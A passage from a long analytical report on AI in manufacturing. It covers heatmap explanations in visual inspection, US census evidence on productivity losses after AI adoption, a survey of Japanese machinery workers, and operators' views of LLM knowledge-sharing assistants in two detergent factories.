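| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Healthy X-rays flagged, of 43 | About 14 | About 10 | 3 |

The heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help the radiologists find more lesions. The radiologists were already cautious, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary scan. Under-reliance fell once again, because radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer correct outputs.

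The radiologists with heatmaps also overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions. The team had expected the opposite. The difference was only about a third of an X-ray per person, and the team reports no significance test for it, but it suggests that heatmaps may make people follow the AI more, whether or not it is right. In Zug, an inspector could quickly spot a false alarm by comparing the red patch with the reference picture, since every good board of a type looks the same. Healthy lungs differ from patient to patient, so a radiologist has no such reference and may find a highlighted shadow convincing.

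To check the radiology heatmaps, the team produced two more sets, each with a different method. Their correlation with the original maps averaged 0.92 for one method and 0.63 for the other. At 0.63, the maps could highlight quite different areas on some X-rays, and even perfect agreement between methods would not prove that the maps show what the network actually based its predictions on. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that people usually did better with AI than without it (in 76 of the 87 studies that made the comparison), but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

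### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The trial in Zug did not test what happens when a heatmap points to the wrong spot on a defective board. This can easily happen in a plant. For example, the heatmap might mark a speck of dust in red, which the inspector sees is harmless, while the board has a faint crack somewhere else.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, created such cases on purpose. In two laboratory experiments in Dresden, each with 30 people from a university's participant pool, volunteers inspected pictures of chocolate moulds holding 81 bars, one of which might have a small fault. Before each picture they read whether the AI considered the mould faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the suspected spot. The AI was simulated, which allowed the researchers to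 place every box themselves. The second experiment used only the type of fault that was hardest to see:

| What the simulated AI did | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a fault and marked it correctly | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Reported a fault but marked an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed a fault | 43.1% | 50.9% (not significant) |
| Reported a fault in a good mould | 9.5% | 6.7% (not significant) |
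| Passed a good mould | 2.8% | 2.2% (not significant) |

Correct boxes almost eliminated errors, but misplaced ones nearly doubled them. Eye tracking suggests why misplaced boxes led to more errors. People spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box, and they looked at the actual fault in 54% of cases, compared with 75%. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong with it and passed the mould, even though the AI had correctly judged the mould faulty.

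Boxes still nearly halved the overall error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Based on the figures in the table, they would do more harm than good only if more than half of those on faulty moulds were misplaced. But if a model regularly highlights the wrong spot for one kind of defect, inspectors will keep passing that defect until customers notice it, even if the average error rate is lower.

The volunteers were mostly young adults without inspection experience, and two thirds of the moulds had a fault, so the exact figures won't carry over to a factory. The mechanism probably applies there too, because the researchers cite similar findings from mammography and luggage screening. The mechanism also supports the idea that highlights mainly guide people's search. A plant could guard against this effect by asking inspectors to scan the whole board before the heatmap appears, although inspections would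 take longer.

### Operators at a press and explanations in words

Heatmaps need a picture, but many operators get warnings based on sensor readings. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, tested two versions of such warnings on three experienced press-line operators in the car industry. The operators dealt with four faults on a simulated control panel. The faults were based on data from a real hydraulic press, such as oil temperature, vibration and piston pressure. One version showed only a warning and an error code. The other added the cause, an indication of the system's confidence and a recommended action.

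According to Apak, the operators put more effort into interpreting the bare warnings and sometimes resisted them, while their trust was steadier with the explained version. They were also sceptical of advice that did not fit the normal running of the line, even if it seemed correct. With three participants, Apak ran no statistical tests and describes patterns without giving scores. The operators also met the same faults in both versions, so they may have remembered some answers. The explained version gave a recommended action as well as reasons, and an operator who is told what to do may not need the reasons. The study is useful mainly as a design for a larger trial.

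Another possibility is to explain the heatmap itself. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write explanations of seven AI visuals, including a heatmap of a circuit board. With these explanations, the 128 participants rated their understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. People with the least experience of such visuals gained most, which is promising for the shop floor.

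Truss and colleagues measured only what people said about their understanding and trust. Nobody in their experiment had to find a defect, so whether such texts help inspectors is still unknown. In Zug, stated trust hardly changed while errors fell from about 13 to 3, so a rise in ratings is a poor guide to inspection results.

### An X-ray line where workers must use the AI

A working plant has to consider whether workers accept an inspection system, as well as how many errors it makes. EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*, a 2023 case study from the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes an unnamed German factory that makes parts for industrial switches and circuit breakers. An automatic X-ray system there checks solder points that a camera cannot reach. It used to raise many false alarms, and a worker had to examine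 each one, which was slow and took a lot of concentration.

The factory added an AI that predicts whether each alarm is real. Workers test the parts it flags as likely errors, and nobody tests the parts whose alarms it classifies as false. Workers can therefore correct the AI when it sends them a good part, but not when it clears a bad one. Under-reliance, the main problem in Zug, cannot arise for cleared parts, and the plant depends entirely on the AI being right about them.

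Interviewees at the company reported less screen time, more breaks, fewer errors and more time for other tasks. They gave no figures, and the system was still new. They did not expect operators to lose their skills, since operators still test the parts that the AI flags, but they thought inexperienced workers might find it harder to acquire those skills.

Workers must use the system once it is in full operation, so the factory tries to win them over beforehand. Any employee can suggest a task to automate. Workers can volunteer for a project once its concept is ready, and the future operators attend the safety check, where they can veto the system. The works council, which represents employees, takes part from the start. EU-OSHA reports that early involvement increased acceptance. It also reports that the company had learned that resistance can grow if there is no transparency and workers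 dislike the automation.

Transparency here seems to mean telling workers about a project early and clearly, because the interviewees mention no heatmaps or other explanations of the model's outputs. Their account fits the petrochemical survey in China, where trust in the people introducing the system mattered most. But it is the company's own account, based on at most five interviews, and a dissatisfied inspector might have described the process differently.

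Fear of job loss also came up, though not specifically because of the X-ray system. The company responds with public question-and-answer sessions, where it explains how jobs will change and assures workers that it does not aim to eliminate them.

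## What US census data show about the cost of integrating AI

The German factory added its AI to a line that already had an X-ray machine, a routine for checking alarms and workers who knew both. Many plants have to put more of this in place, which costs money and disrupts production before the AI brings any return.

Some of the work is technical. A machine's controller may be twenty years old and not designed to share its readings. The program that tracks which job is on which machine may come from a different supplier than the one that handles orders, stock and delivery dates. Records have gaps or lack the labels a model needs to learn from, such as which castings later cracked. When materials or equipment change, someone has to notice that the model is out of date and retrain it. Data scientists also seldom know the shop floor well, and production staff seldom know what a model can do.

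### From a furnace sensor to a work order

Yamamoto, Álvaro and Sandström (2024), in *Challenges in designing a human-centred AI system in manufacturing*, helped a large manufacturer of power distribution equipment in Sweden to plan this work. The company had a prototype model for detecting unusual temperatures in its casting furnaces and had to decide what should happen after an alarm. In the table, the steps from the alarm to the diagnosis follow the company's plan, and the others are typical of such systems.

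| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Sends the furnace temperature to the controller | The sensor ages and reads five degrees too high |
| Data collection | Software copies, cleans and stores the readings | An old controller keeps only the latest value, or nobody links the readings to the alloy in the furnace |
| Model | Compares the readings with normal ones and flags an anomaly | The plant has changed its process since the training data |
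| Alarm | Appears on the furnace workers' screen | Workers have stopped looking after many false alarms |
| Diagnosis | A worker checks the furnace or asks a process engineer, who may call the supplier | The night shift has nobody experienced enough |
| Work order | A planner books a technician, a spare part and a stop in production | The planning software has already promised the furnace to an urgent order |
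| Feedback | The technician records what was wrong | The technician closes the order with "checked, OK", so nobody learns whether the alarm was right |

False alarms are a problem even when the model is good. For example, a model that checks 20 furnaces once an hour and wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings would raise about five false alarms a day (the figures are invented). If one furnace a month develops a real fault, workers would see nearly 150 false alarms for each real one.

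In February 2023, Yamamoto and colleagues held a four-hour workshop on the furnace system with engineers, technicians, data scientists and process improvement specialists. The participants found that one alarm could lead to many different routines, depending on its urgency, the model's confidence and the skill of the person on duty. The screen had to suit all of these routines, and its design also depended on the model and its data. One participant compared the model to wallpaper and complained that "we haven't seen the design of the whole house". Nobody had invited the furnace workers, who would use the system most, so the participants had to guess how the furnace workers did their jobs.

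Ten months later, the researchers ran a workshop on a camera system for checking an assembly step, and this time operators took part. The operators trained a small image model to see how it behaved, then acted out scenarios with a paper kit. They could quickly settle practical questions. For example, they decided against sending alarms to mobile devices because assemblers stay in one place and a fixed screen is enough. This workshop went better, but the researchers had also changed the materials and shortened the list of questions, so the improvement may not be due to the operators alone.

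### How many plants use AI

The Swedish case shows what integration involves, but not its cost. The best evidence on cost comes from McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a compulsory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021, and linked about 28,500 plants' answers to official records of output, staff and equipment. They also combined a Census survey of AI use in 2017 with financial records for about 55,000 manufacturing firms.

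The 2021 survey defined AI as a system that learns about its environment and then predicts, recommends or decides to reach a goal set by people. Respondents, usually plant managers, reported whether they used AI in six areas, including quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots. The survey found that 22.8% of plants used any AI, and on average AI covered about 8% of production. It also found that 64.6% used "predictive analytics", defined as statistical or algorithm-based models that make predictions from data. A gradient boosting model that predicts tool life could fit either definition, so managers may have counted some such models as analytics.

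The team combined each plant's answers into an index of how heavily it used AI. The results below give the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in this index, which is roughly the typical distance between a plant and the average. They don't compare plants that use AI with plants that don't.

More recent figures come from a Census survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of all US businesses had used AI in the period ending on 3 May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows a rate of 24.6% by early October.

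Manufacturing lags many other sectors in AI use. Digit Software's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023*, a vendor's tally of Census data, puts the share of manufacturers using AI at 13.9% in February 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* places the sector in the lower half nationally. Comparing the 13.9% with the vendor's starting point of 1.8% in September 2023 is misleading, because part of the rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI use "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function.

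The 13.9% also doesn't mean that AI use has fallen since 2021, because the 2021 survey covered plants instead of firms and used a checklist, which reminds managers of AI uses they might otherwise forget. The newer figure is a poor guide to AI use on the shop floor, since it includes manufacturers whose sales offices draft advertisements with a chatbot, even if their machines have no AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper on all sectors, the most common uses were sales and marketing (52% of the firms using AI), strategy (45%) and IT (41%).

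### How large is the early loss?

Plants with more AI were slightly less productive, meaning that they got less output from the same labour and equipment, after McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size, industry, management, staff education, computer spending, equipment and other factors. Without such adjustments, a comparison would make AI look better than it is, because large and well-run plants use more of it and would do well anyway.

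| Comparison | Effect of one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% lower productivity |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower productivity |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having expertise, 2021 | 44% lower productivity |

The last figure has attracted the most attention and is the least certain. It was estimated with an instrumental variable, a method used when researchers cannot assign a treatment at random. The variable must make some plants use more AI but have no other connection with productivity. McElheran and colleagues used managers' answers to a question about what prevented or delayed the use of AI. They counted a plant as having no shortage of expertise if its manager did not name a lack of AI expertise.

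These plants scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index than similar plants, and their output per worker was about 6% lower (0.064 on the logarithmic scale the team used). If expertise affects productivity only through AI, the small difference in AI must have caused the whole 6%. A full standard deviation of AI would then have a much larger effect:

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77

On the logarithmic scale, that is a loss of 54% in output per worker. After adjusting for equipment as well, the team got −0.587, which converts to a percentage as follows:

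e^(−0.587) − 1 ≈ −0.44, or a loss of 44%

The calculation multiplies any flaw in the comparison by about twelve (1 / 0.083). If plants without an expertise problem were 1% less productive for some reason unrelated to AI, that alone would add 0.12 to the estimated loss on the same scale.

The published shares of managers naming each barrier add up to almost 100%, which suggests that each manager gave only one answer. The "no shortage" group would then include everyone who gave a different answer, about 88% of plants, including those that see no use for AI and those that find it too expensive. Managers who named a lack of expertise may have looked into AI more seriously, and their plants may have been better run from the start.

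McElheran and colleagues tested for problems of this kind. In workshops that make small custom orders, and in firms with a single plant, managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use. If the method is sound, the answers should not predict productivity in these groups either, and they did not. However, the margins of error in both groups include the 6% difference found in the full sample, so the test is weak.

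The estimate that AI cuts productivity by 44% applies to plants that would adopt AI only if they had the expertise, about 3% of the sample, and not to the typical plant. These plants often belong to larger firms and spend more than most on cloud computing, but they are much less likely to be highly digitalised, so they may lack good data. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65%.

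A loss of 1% to 2% is the safer estimate for plants in general, and it fits better with what executives report. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey covered all kinds of firms and AI, but executives would be much more likely to overlook a 1% loss than a 44% loss.

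Older reports of the study give a larger loss. In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues described the same estimate of −0.59 as a loss of over 60 percentage points, and MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* repeats that figure. McElheran and colleagues had corrected the conversion to 44% by July 2025. The December 2025 version, which the team still labels preliminary, keeps the correction and is more careful about cause, describing the estimate as one piece of evidence among several and not a definitive causal effect.

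### Unfinished stock, robots and jobs

A J-curve is a path on which performance first falls and later rises above its starting point. McElheran and colleagues looked for signs of what happens inside a plant during the fall, using the same instrumental variable. With one standard deviation more AI:

- Unfinished stock (parts waiting between production steps) grew by $2.9 million more. The average plant's grew by about $0.4 million.
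- The number of industrial robots was about 50% higher. The average plant had fewer than two.
- Employment was about 43% lower.

These sizes are as doubtful as the 44%, but the directions are plausible. Many US plants keep little unfinished stock so that problems show up quickly. If an AI system changes the pace of one step, parts pile up before the next, and a cautious manager may keep extra parts in case the system fails. The survey year also matters, since component shortages left many factories with half-finished products in 2021. The team adjusted for industry, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all.

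To measure the recovery, the team followed firms that had adopted AI by 2017. Over the next four years, one standard deviation more AI went with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. Firms with more AI had lost about 2% of their productivity by 2017, so an average gain of 0.3% would not make up the average loss. This comparison is rough because the two measures of productivity differ, but the team also says it cannot tell when the benefits overtake the costs.

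The recovery may also look better than it was, because the calculation includes only firms that still existed in 2021 and so leaves out any that adopted AI, lost money and closed. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effects could be less favorable than their estimates.

### Why older firms lost most

The effect of AI varied a lot with a firm's age. The table gives estimates calculated from the published coefficients, again for a one-standard-deviation increase in AI.

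| Age of firm | Productivity, 2012 to 2017 | Extra revenue growth, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.9% |
| 13 years | 0% | +1.0% |
| 25 years (about average) | −2% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4% | −0.2% |

Young firms gained from the start, while the oldest firms lost and had not recovered by 2021. Only firms of intermediate age followed anything like a J-curve, with a very short rise after the initial fall. An average that falls and then rises can therefore hide quite different results for firms of different ages.

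McElheran and colleagues argue that older firms have more to lose from adopting AI than start-ups, which have little to unlearn. An older firm's productivity depends on years of experience with particular machines, customised software and established routines, and much of this may be useless with a new system.

The researchers could check this because the plant survey also covered structured management practices, such as tracking performance figures, setting production targets and looking for the causes of problems. Among plants at least 25 years old, those that used one standard deviation more AI had management scores about 0.83 standard deviations lower. Two practices that involve ordinary employees fell significantly, with non-managers reviewing performance figures less often and fewer employees knowing the production targets.

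To show the value of such practices, the researchers cite an earlier study of a US car plant where line workers wrote problems on whiteboards. Managers used the notes to fix faults for everyone at the same position. A plant that replaces such a routine with a model may lose information that no sensor records, such as a part becoming harder to fit, so the cost of integration depends partly on human factors.

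The team describes the result as plants giving up their practices, but the estimate compares plants in a single survey year, so it does not show any plant giving them up. More generally, plants with more structured production management used more AI, so the two can go together.

McElheran and colleagues then estimated how much of the productivity loss in older plants came from weaker management. They used an experiment in Indian factories that had measured how much management practices raise productivity. Combined with the drop of 0.83, its result implies a loss of about 32%, compared with a total estimated loss of 68%. The December 2025 version of the paper therefore attributes roughly half of the loss to management practices, while the April version attributed a third.

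The change seems to come from arithmetic rather than new evidence. The loss from management is about 0.40 out of 1.13 on the logarithmic scale, or about a third, but 32 out of 68 in percentages, or nearly half. A third is the better figure because logarithmic losses can be added, while a plant that loses 32% and then 53% of the rest has lost 68%, not 85%. Both totals depend on the same uncertain method as the 44%.

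Firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets lost less from adopting AI than others did. Plants that did not adopt AI but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere had about 40% higher output per worker, according to a similar instrumental-variable estimate. An effect that large is again hard to believe, but a firm could reasonably accept a loss at one plant to learn something it can use at ten others.

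### Disruption or uncounted investment?

Measured productivity can fall without a plant working less well. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the study's authors, had earlier helped develop another explanation for such a fall, which is that the statistics leave out a kind of investment.

Suppose 100 workers at a plant produce $10 million of value a year (the figures are invented). For one year, ten of them label data, redesign routines and train colleagues for a new AI system, and output falls to $9 million. Official statistics show a 10% fall in productivity. But the ten workers have built something that will be useful for years, and if it is worth $1 million, the plant has produced as much as before. When the system later raises output, the statistics include the gain but not the investment that produced it. Measured productivity therefore falls and then rises in a J-curve, even though total output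 in this example, including the investment, never fell.

The difference between investment and disruption matters to a plant manager, because a firm can plan for the cost of an investment but might avoid losses from disruption by integrating AI better. McElheran and colleagues reply that measurement alone does not explain the fall, because they observed costly adjustment directly in the rise in unfinished stock, the purchase of robots and the loss of jobs.

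Unfinished stock is the strongest of these signs of a real loss, because parts that pile up between machines suggest poor coordination. The weaker management practices also suggest a real loss. Robots and job cuts are weaker evidence, because a plant that was simply investing in automation would show both. The fall in profits is also ambiguous, because a firm that treats its integration work as a running cost reports lower profits that year, however valuable the result.

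Both explanations can be true, but the study cannot show how much each contributes because it does not measure the hours plants spent labelling data or redesigning work. Uncounted investment could plausibly explain all of the average loss of 1% to 2%. To explain a loss of 44%, it would have to absorb nearly half of a plant's output, so disruption would be the more likely cause if that estimate is right.

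### What plant managers named as barriers

The same 2021 survey recorded why plants had not adopted AI or had delayed adopting it. McElheran and colleagues weighted the answers to represent all roughly 300,000 US manufacturing plants.

| Answer | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| Cost | 43.2% |
| No use for AI in the business | 28.4% |
| Lack of expertise | 12.3% |
| Employee attitudes | 9.4% |
| No barriers, AI is widely used | 5.5% |
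| Uncertainty about regulation or standards | 1.0% |

Cost comes first by a wide margin in the census data, whereas the experts in the 2019 European survey most often named ease of implementation. The difference may come from the answer options, since the published ones include nothing about old machines, missing data or connecting software. A manager whose controllers could not share their readings would probably have chosen cost, because to a plant manager integration mostly means paying for consultants, new sensors and lost production.

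Managers who answered that they had no use for AI may have had good reason. A workshop that makes a different part every day may never collect enough examples of any one part to train a model.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity does not predict whether it uses AI. AI use is more common in larger plants and in those with cloud computing, predictive analytics and structured management of production. The researchers conclude that a lack of organisational readiness is a key barrier, so a productive plant may still be poorly prepared for AI.

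"Employee attitudes" is the only answer about workers, and it is hard to interpret. It could mean fear for jobs, distrust of models that nobody can explain, or dislike of change. Managers answered for their employees, and those in plants without AI were guessing how staff would react. If each manager gave only the main barrier, attitudes may be a lesser problem in many plants beyond the 9.4% that named them. Unionised plants used slightly more AI than otherwise similar ones, so workers may not have been the obstacle where they were best organised.

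### Workers in Japan's machinery industry

Morikawa (2026), in *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, surveyed the same 1,609 workers in Japan's machinery industry in November 2024 and November 2025, and weighted the answers to match the industry's workforce by age, gender and branch. The share who used AI at work rose from 14.4% to 34.2% over that year.

Users estimated what share of their tasks they did with AI and how much more efficient it made them. Multiplying the two gives the gain for the whole job. If someone uses AI for 10% of their tasks and does those tasks 30% more efficiently, the gain is 3%.

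| Average in 2025 | All users | Users in both years | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 11.5% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency gain on those tasks | 18.8% | 25.6% | 14.9% |
| Gain for the whole job | 3.4% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

The average gain for the whole job is slightly higher than the product of the two averages, because people who use AI for more of their tasks also tend to report larger gains on those tasks. Most people gain little, and the median gain is 1%. Morikawa estimates that productivity across the whole industry, including people who do not use AI, was 1.1% higher in 2025 than it would have been without AI.

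Morikawa's survey could not have detected an early productivity loss, although its result looks like the opposite of the American one. The lowest efficiency gain respondents could enter was 0%, so nobody could report that AI had slowed them down. Workers were also judging their own tasks, and would not necessarily notice parts piling up at the next station or the cost of connecting an old machine. The American study measured productivity from official records of what whole plants produced.

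The technology also differed. The American plants reported on AI in production in 2021, before chatbots were widely used, while Morikawa mentions document preparation and image processing as typical tasks. Of the Japanese users, 40.4% used AI for research and development and only 19.0% for production management. Drafting a report with a chatbot avoids most of the integration costs because the chatbot doesn't have to be connected to production equipment.

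The figures support the idea that gains come with time. People who used AI in both years reported that their gain for the whole job rose from 5.3% to 6.0%. Morikawa points out that some of their lead over new users is probably due to selection, because people whose work suits AI tend to start earlier. The 2.5% of respondents who gave up AI after 2024 had gained only 1.7% from it.

Morikawa also asked whether the workplace should use more AI and robots. Of the respondents, 12.8% said their use should be "significantly increased", and another 68.7% said "increased". Support reached about 90% among people who already used AI, and it was stronger where staff were scarce. Morikawa concludes that fear of losing jobs to AI is limited in the industry for now.

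That is encouraging but weak evidence about the shop floor. The question combined AI with robots, and two of its three answers were in favour of more of them. The sample included only people still working in the industry in 2025, so it missed anyone who had lost a job there to automation and not found another. People can also want more AI in general and still ignore an alarm from a model they distrust. The sample mixes researchers and office staff with production workers, and the study gives no separate results for machine operators, although Morikawa recorded people's occupations.

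## AI assistants that collect operators' knowledge

Experienced operators know things about their machines that aren't in the manuals. A factory loses that knowledge when they retire and can't draw on it when they are on another shift. Some manufacturers want AI assistants to collect it. An operator describes how they fixed a fault, the software stores the description, and the next person who encounters the fault can ask for it. Because operators supply the data as well as use the system, they have reason to care who reads their descriptions.

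### Four versions in two detergent factories

*Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-year test of such assistants at two detergent factories in different European countries. The factories run day and night in three shifts, usually with two operators per line, and can switch between more than a hundred products. Managers started the project because they had noticed large differences in performance between shifts and wanted to raise production and shorten training.

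| Phase | What people tested | Who took part | Comments collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A researcher playing the assistant over a headset while operators worked | 6 operators | 18 |
| 2 | A text chatbot with data from a simulated production line | 11 operators and managers | 55 |
| 3 | A phone assistant with live machine data and some use of a language model | 5 operators, 3 managers | 60 |
| 4 | A chatbot built on a language model | 8 operators, 5 managers | 118 |

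The study lists 40 participants, but six of the entries are people who had taken part in an earlier phase, so there were at most 34 different people. Most tests lasted about 30 minutes, and nobody used an assistant for long in real work. The 251 comments are good evidence of what people hoped for and objected to, but the study has no figures on downtime or output. The researchers usually spoke to operators without a manager present, which probably made the answers franker.

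### How the assistant finds an answer

The last version used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since surpassed. Such a model has no information about a particular factory's filling machine and may produce a plausible but false answer, an error known as hallucination. To reduce this risk, Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant passages and then instructs the model to answer from them.

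It cuts manuals and operators' reports into passages of about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Another model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software does the same with an operator's question and picks the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

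In a simplified example with invented figures, each vector has only two numbers. The question "Why is the filler foaming?" is (3, 4), a report about froth in the filling machine is (4, 3), and an instruction for changing labels is (5, 0). All three vectors have a length of 5. The report scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the instruction scores 15 / 25 = 0.6, so the software picks the report, although its wording differs from the question's. Real vectors have more than a thousand numbers.

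The assistant gives one answer from the official documents and another from operators' reports, and the operator can open the source passages for each. To add a report, an operator fills in the location, the fault, its cause and the solution, and can ask "why?" up to five times to find the root cause. For example, the line stopped because a canister was too light, the canister was too light because the filler was foaming, and the filler was foaming because the line was running too fast for that detergent. The language model checks the reasoning and compares it with earlier reports. An expert operator has to approve the report before it is added to the stored knowledge.

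### What people used it for

In the tests, participants asked for help with recent faults, looked up standard procedures and recorded their own solutions. Earlier versions also stored machine settings and showed production charts. One recommended running the line faster or slower and gave a reason, such as the weight of the last canister.

Everyone saw the benefit of sharing solutions to faults. An operator estimated that each team lost about half an hour a day to problems that someone had already solved, and a manager estimated a few hours a week, which is about the same. The assistant could save only part of this time, because someone must first have recorded the solution. One manager worried about wasting time on a search when the history held no answer.

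Participants mostly expected beginners to benefit. They disagreed about sharing the settings that make a line run faster, so the researchers concentrated on faults.

### Cameras on the line

For the second and third phases, the team installed cameras that tracked where operators stood, so that the assistant could suggest suitable replies, such as the error codes of the nearest machine. The software reduced each person to a skeleton of 18 points, which could not be used to identify anyone, and factory staff had no access to the data. Posters along the line explained the cameras, and the workers' council and every operator the researchers spoke to approved them.

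An operator put a sticker over a camera. Managers pressed the researchers to repair the system, but the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off.

*LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025), a later dissertation, links the sabotage to mistrust about whether managers could see the raw video. It suggests that operators may have stayed silent in the early talks to avoid drawing attention to themselves. Both explanations are guesses, but the sticker shows that a strong objection can go undetected despite a council's approval and friendly interviews.

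Most operators worried that managers would monitor them or judge their work unfairly. The majority still accepted tracking as long as managers could not see the data, and one wanted enough cameras to cover the whole line. Cameras seem to have bothered people more than a chatbot did. The last version had no cameras, and the three operators and one manager who tested it at the first factory reported no privacy concerns, although one operator advised caution if each person were to get a profile.

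Operators also had a practical reason to resist better data. They often told managers that the existing production figures were wrong, which gave them a defence when output was low, and an accurate record would take that defence away. Kernan Freire and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators entered incomplete data to withhold information from managers.

Monitoring may also affect safety. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI at work, cites a study in which workers under AI-based supervision or control were more likely to report accidents and injuries. The supervision may not be the cause, since dangerous workplaces may be more likely to introduce it.

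### Blame for a recorded answer

The evidence on blame is less direct. Kernan Freire and colleagues ask who is accountable when a colleague's recorded advice turns out to be wrong. They report a manager's warning that inadequate answers could endanger safety, but they don't quote any operator who feared blame for a recorded solution.

Such a fear would be reasonable, though. One participant described how an operator had poured water over a canister in the filling machine to get a stopped line moving. The assistant is supposed to collect tricks like this, but whoever records one may also be admitting that they departed from the standard procedures managers wanted everyone to follow.

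The researchers kept contributors anonymous, as agreed with the operators. This protects the person who writes a report, but the reader cannot tell whether a trusted expert or a beginner wrote it. Anonymity also leaves more responsibility with the expert who approves the report and the operator who acts on it.

The study recommends reminding operators that they remain responsible for their decisions. In the opinion piece *AI manufacturing must start with workers*, Holmes (2026), a consultant, agrees that a qualified person should stay responsible, but adds that workers must be free to raise doubts without pressure to accept the AI's answer. This matters because operators who are responsible for their decisions need the time to check the advice and the authority to reject it.

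### Effort, status and contact with colleagues

Operators spend time recording solutions that save time for others. They wanted short exchanges with the assistant, and some thought an error code and a brief description were enough, but another pointed out that some faults have no code. One operator said the biggest problem with earlier systems was keeping them up to date, because nobody had time. The standard instructions dated from 2003 or 2004, and staff had never adopted the tablets the factory bought for documentation seven years earlier.

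The most eager contributors were experts who already trained beginners as part of their job. This suggests that paid time to write reports might help at least as much as a better chatbot.

Managers said some operators hid what they knew to keep their power. Operators said they didn't share machine settings because the right settings depend on the product and the state of the line, and because everyone has their own technique. One said management's accusation of not sharing came from a misunderstanding about the fault in question. Both sides may be right about different people, and a manager who sees an empty report can't tell whether the operator is hiding a trick or can't put it into words.

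Refusing to share knowledge is also risky, because operators who avoid the assistant may fall behind colleagues who use it if it works. At least one operator wanted to know whether and how others had reached higher speeds.

Several operators preferred to learn from a person, and a manager thought asking an expert on the spot could be quicker and more thorough. The researchers warn that an assistant could reduce conversation between colleagues and take away some of the satisfaction of solving a problem together. Their short tests could not measure either effect. Kernan Freire also notes that production pressure already leaves operators little time to talk, so an assistant might partly fill that gap. It would be most useful when the only person who knows the answer is not at work.

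### Where managers and operators disagreed

The table shows the typical positions, although neither group was unanimous.

| Question | Managers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Do operators share enough knowledge? | No, and some hide it | Some said yes, especially those who distrusted management |
| Why do faults go unrecorded? | Operators are often idle and don't make the effort | The line leaves no time, and the reporting system is unreliable |
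| How much detail should a report have? | As much as possible | Only enough to find and use the solution |
| How should people run a line? | By a single best practice | Some preferred their own settings |
| Are the production figures accurate? | Yes | Often not |
| Does management support new tools properly? | Yes, the tools work well enough | Several said it never fully commits |

Each side had some evidence. An operator admitted that people often turned over the routine maintenance cards without doing the tasks. But many of the factory's systems were outdated and incompatible, and poor Wi-Fi sometimes made operators wait 30 seconds for the assistant's answer.

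According to the dissertation, operators disdained management's first ideas but became more enthusiastic over the three-year project, largely because they had a say in the design. This is the judgement of the person who built the assistant, and some operators remained distrustful. Juurinen and Granroth (2026) also argue against top-down development in *From Factory Floor to 'Collectively Intelligent' Solutions*, after designing a data platform with operators at a forest-industry company in Northern Europe.

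### Why better explanations would not remove these worries

These worries do not depend on how hard the model is to understand. The assistant showed the passages behind its answers, and the advice on line speed came with a reason. An operator could understand all of this and still object to a manager reading the record, because it might expose the operator's weaknesses. Such exposure was one of the threats that participants rated in the Chinese experiment on opacity.

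Operators need to understand where their data goes. If Kernan Freire is right about the sticker, the operator believed that managers might be able to watch the video, despite posters saying otherwise. The workers' council approved the project while many details were still vague and then had no further part in it, so even a formal right to be consulted about monitoring may achieve little if consultation ends at the planning stage. The dissertation suggests masking names and times in the records so that managers cannot misuse them.

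### When an evaluator can see who relied on AI

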